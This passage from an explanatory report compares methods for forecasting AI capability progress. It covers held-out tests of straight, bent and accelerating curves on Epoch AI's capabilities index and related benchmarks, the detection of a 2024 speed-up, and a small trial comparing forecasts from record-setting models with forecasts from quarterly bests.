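Their published scores allow a rough check of the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 units in June 2024, and the frontier had been rising by 0.35 units a year until that spring. At that pace, the frontier would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The shortfall of 0.44 units equals nearly ten months of progress at the long-run rate. Their trend line may have been closer, because they fitted it to a longer history.

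New results also change the scores of older models, so a strict test requires re-estimating the whole index using only the results available on the forecast date. Pimpale and colleagues did this when they calculated their general score.

### Which curves predicted the speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a larger held-out test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code with few attempts and no outside tools.

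Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and other models
- a line that could bend once, if the data supported a bend
- five curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024 and forecast all later results. Epoch then added one observation at a time and refitted. It measured the error for the next observation and for everything within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use six months as the main horizon. It also checked whether a different curve came first when it left out single results or blocks of results.

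The pair of separate lines forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves also forecast well on each measure, so the test supports an acceleration but does not show what shape it took. For WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect, and AI companies have trained their models less for that kind of task.

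The three results that support acceleration overlap, since the ECI includes METR's horizons and several of the mathematics benchmarks. The measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers during training, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

A held-out test prevents later data from influencing the fitted slopes, but the choice of which curves to fit can still reflect hindsight. By 2026, forecasters knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them and no results to fit it to.

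### Finding a break and forecasting one

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated when the ECI sped up. It fitted a line with one bend to 17 record-setters from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch described as a 90% acceleration.

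The evidence for a bend is fairly good, but the bend's date and size are uncertain. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. By AIC, the bent line was about 13 times as well supported as the straight one, or about four times after the usual small-sample correction, since there are only 17 points.

The estimated date is also five months before the first reasoning models in the data, o1-preview and o1-mini. This may be because the method required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, as Epoch's later study found, a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to get high enough afterwards.

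A forecaster in April 2024 could not have used this break, because most of the evidence for it came later. A line through the record-setters since GPT-4 had a slope of 3.1 points a year at the end of June 2024, 8.7 by December and 12.0 by the following June, so a forecaster who refitted it regularly needed more than a year to get close to the new pace. The break did help with later forecasts once it had been found. In Epoch's September 2026 table, the best score rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, almost exactly the pace after the break.

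Detecting a break sooner means accepting more false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress and looked for a doubling of its pace. With moderate noise, their method found a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported a doubling in 38% of simulations that had none. If the chance of a real doubling were 10% and the method never missed one, only 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

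### Comparing the two series directly

No published study appears to have compared forecasts from record-setters with forecasts from annual or quarterly bests on the same AI data. Berdahl and colleagues found that marathon records alone can hide much of the structure of the underlying process, but this finding doesn't show which series gives better forecasts of AI progress.

Epoch's 2026 study comes closest to testing which series to use. It repeated its analysis on record-setters, a daily running best, straight lines drawn between records, and the main numbered releases of three companies, whether or not they set records. The main conclusions held for all four. But the study compared curves only within each version of the data. The curves forecast daily values in the daily versions and releases in the others, so a lower error in one version would not mean that it was the better series to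 use.

A direct comparison needs one target for both series, such as the highest ECI score that any model will have reached six months later. The test could work as follows:

1. Choose regular forecast dates, such as the end of each quarter, and use only the models and test results available by then.
2. Fit the same type of curve to the record-setters and to the quarterly bests, with the same starting date.
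3. Turn both fits into forecasts of the running best. For quarterly bests, this means simulating future quarters with their scatter and taking the highest result so far.
4. Compare both forecasts with the actual score and with the no-change baseline, then move on to the next date.

The forecaster should repeat the test for the best score of a single future quarter, since a series that predicts records well may be worse at predicting an ordinary quarter. Forecasts for overlapping periods are affected by the same unexpected results, so the forecaster should count them as fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

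Epoch's scores up to December 2025 are enough for a small, simplified trial. The forecasts in the next table come from straight lines fitted to the two series from GPT-4 onwards, with each model at its release date. The trial skips the simulation in step 3, but if a line is below the standing record, the forecast is that record.

| Forecast date | Target date | No change | Record-setters | Quarterly bests | Actual |
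|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | December 2024 | 132.3 | 132.3 | 132.3 | 142.3 |
| September 2024 | March 2025 | 136.4 | 136.4 | 137.6 | 142.3 |
| December 2024 | June 2025 | 142.3 | 142.3 | 144.2 | 148.8 |
| March 2025 | September 2025 | 142.3 | 143.9 | 147.7 | 150.0 |
| June 2025 | December 2025 | 148.8 | 152.6 | 152.8 | 154.0 |
| Average miss | | 7.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 | |

Quarterly bests did better here, mainly because their line was steeper and every forecast in the table was too low. The steeper line would have done worse if progress had slowed. It was steeper because the quarterly bests fell after GPT-4 and then climbed quickly, while the record-setters started from GPT-4's high score and had no further entry until February 2024.

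Five overlapping forecasts from one period of acceleration can't show which series is better, and the scores include information from later tests. The starting date also affected the forecasts much more than the choice of series did. If the lines fitted in December 2024 start in 2024 instead of 2023, the forecasts for June 2025 rise by 8 to 11 points, to 152.9 using record-setters and 152.2 using quarterly bests, both too high. Changing the series moved the forecasts by about 2 points at most.
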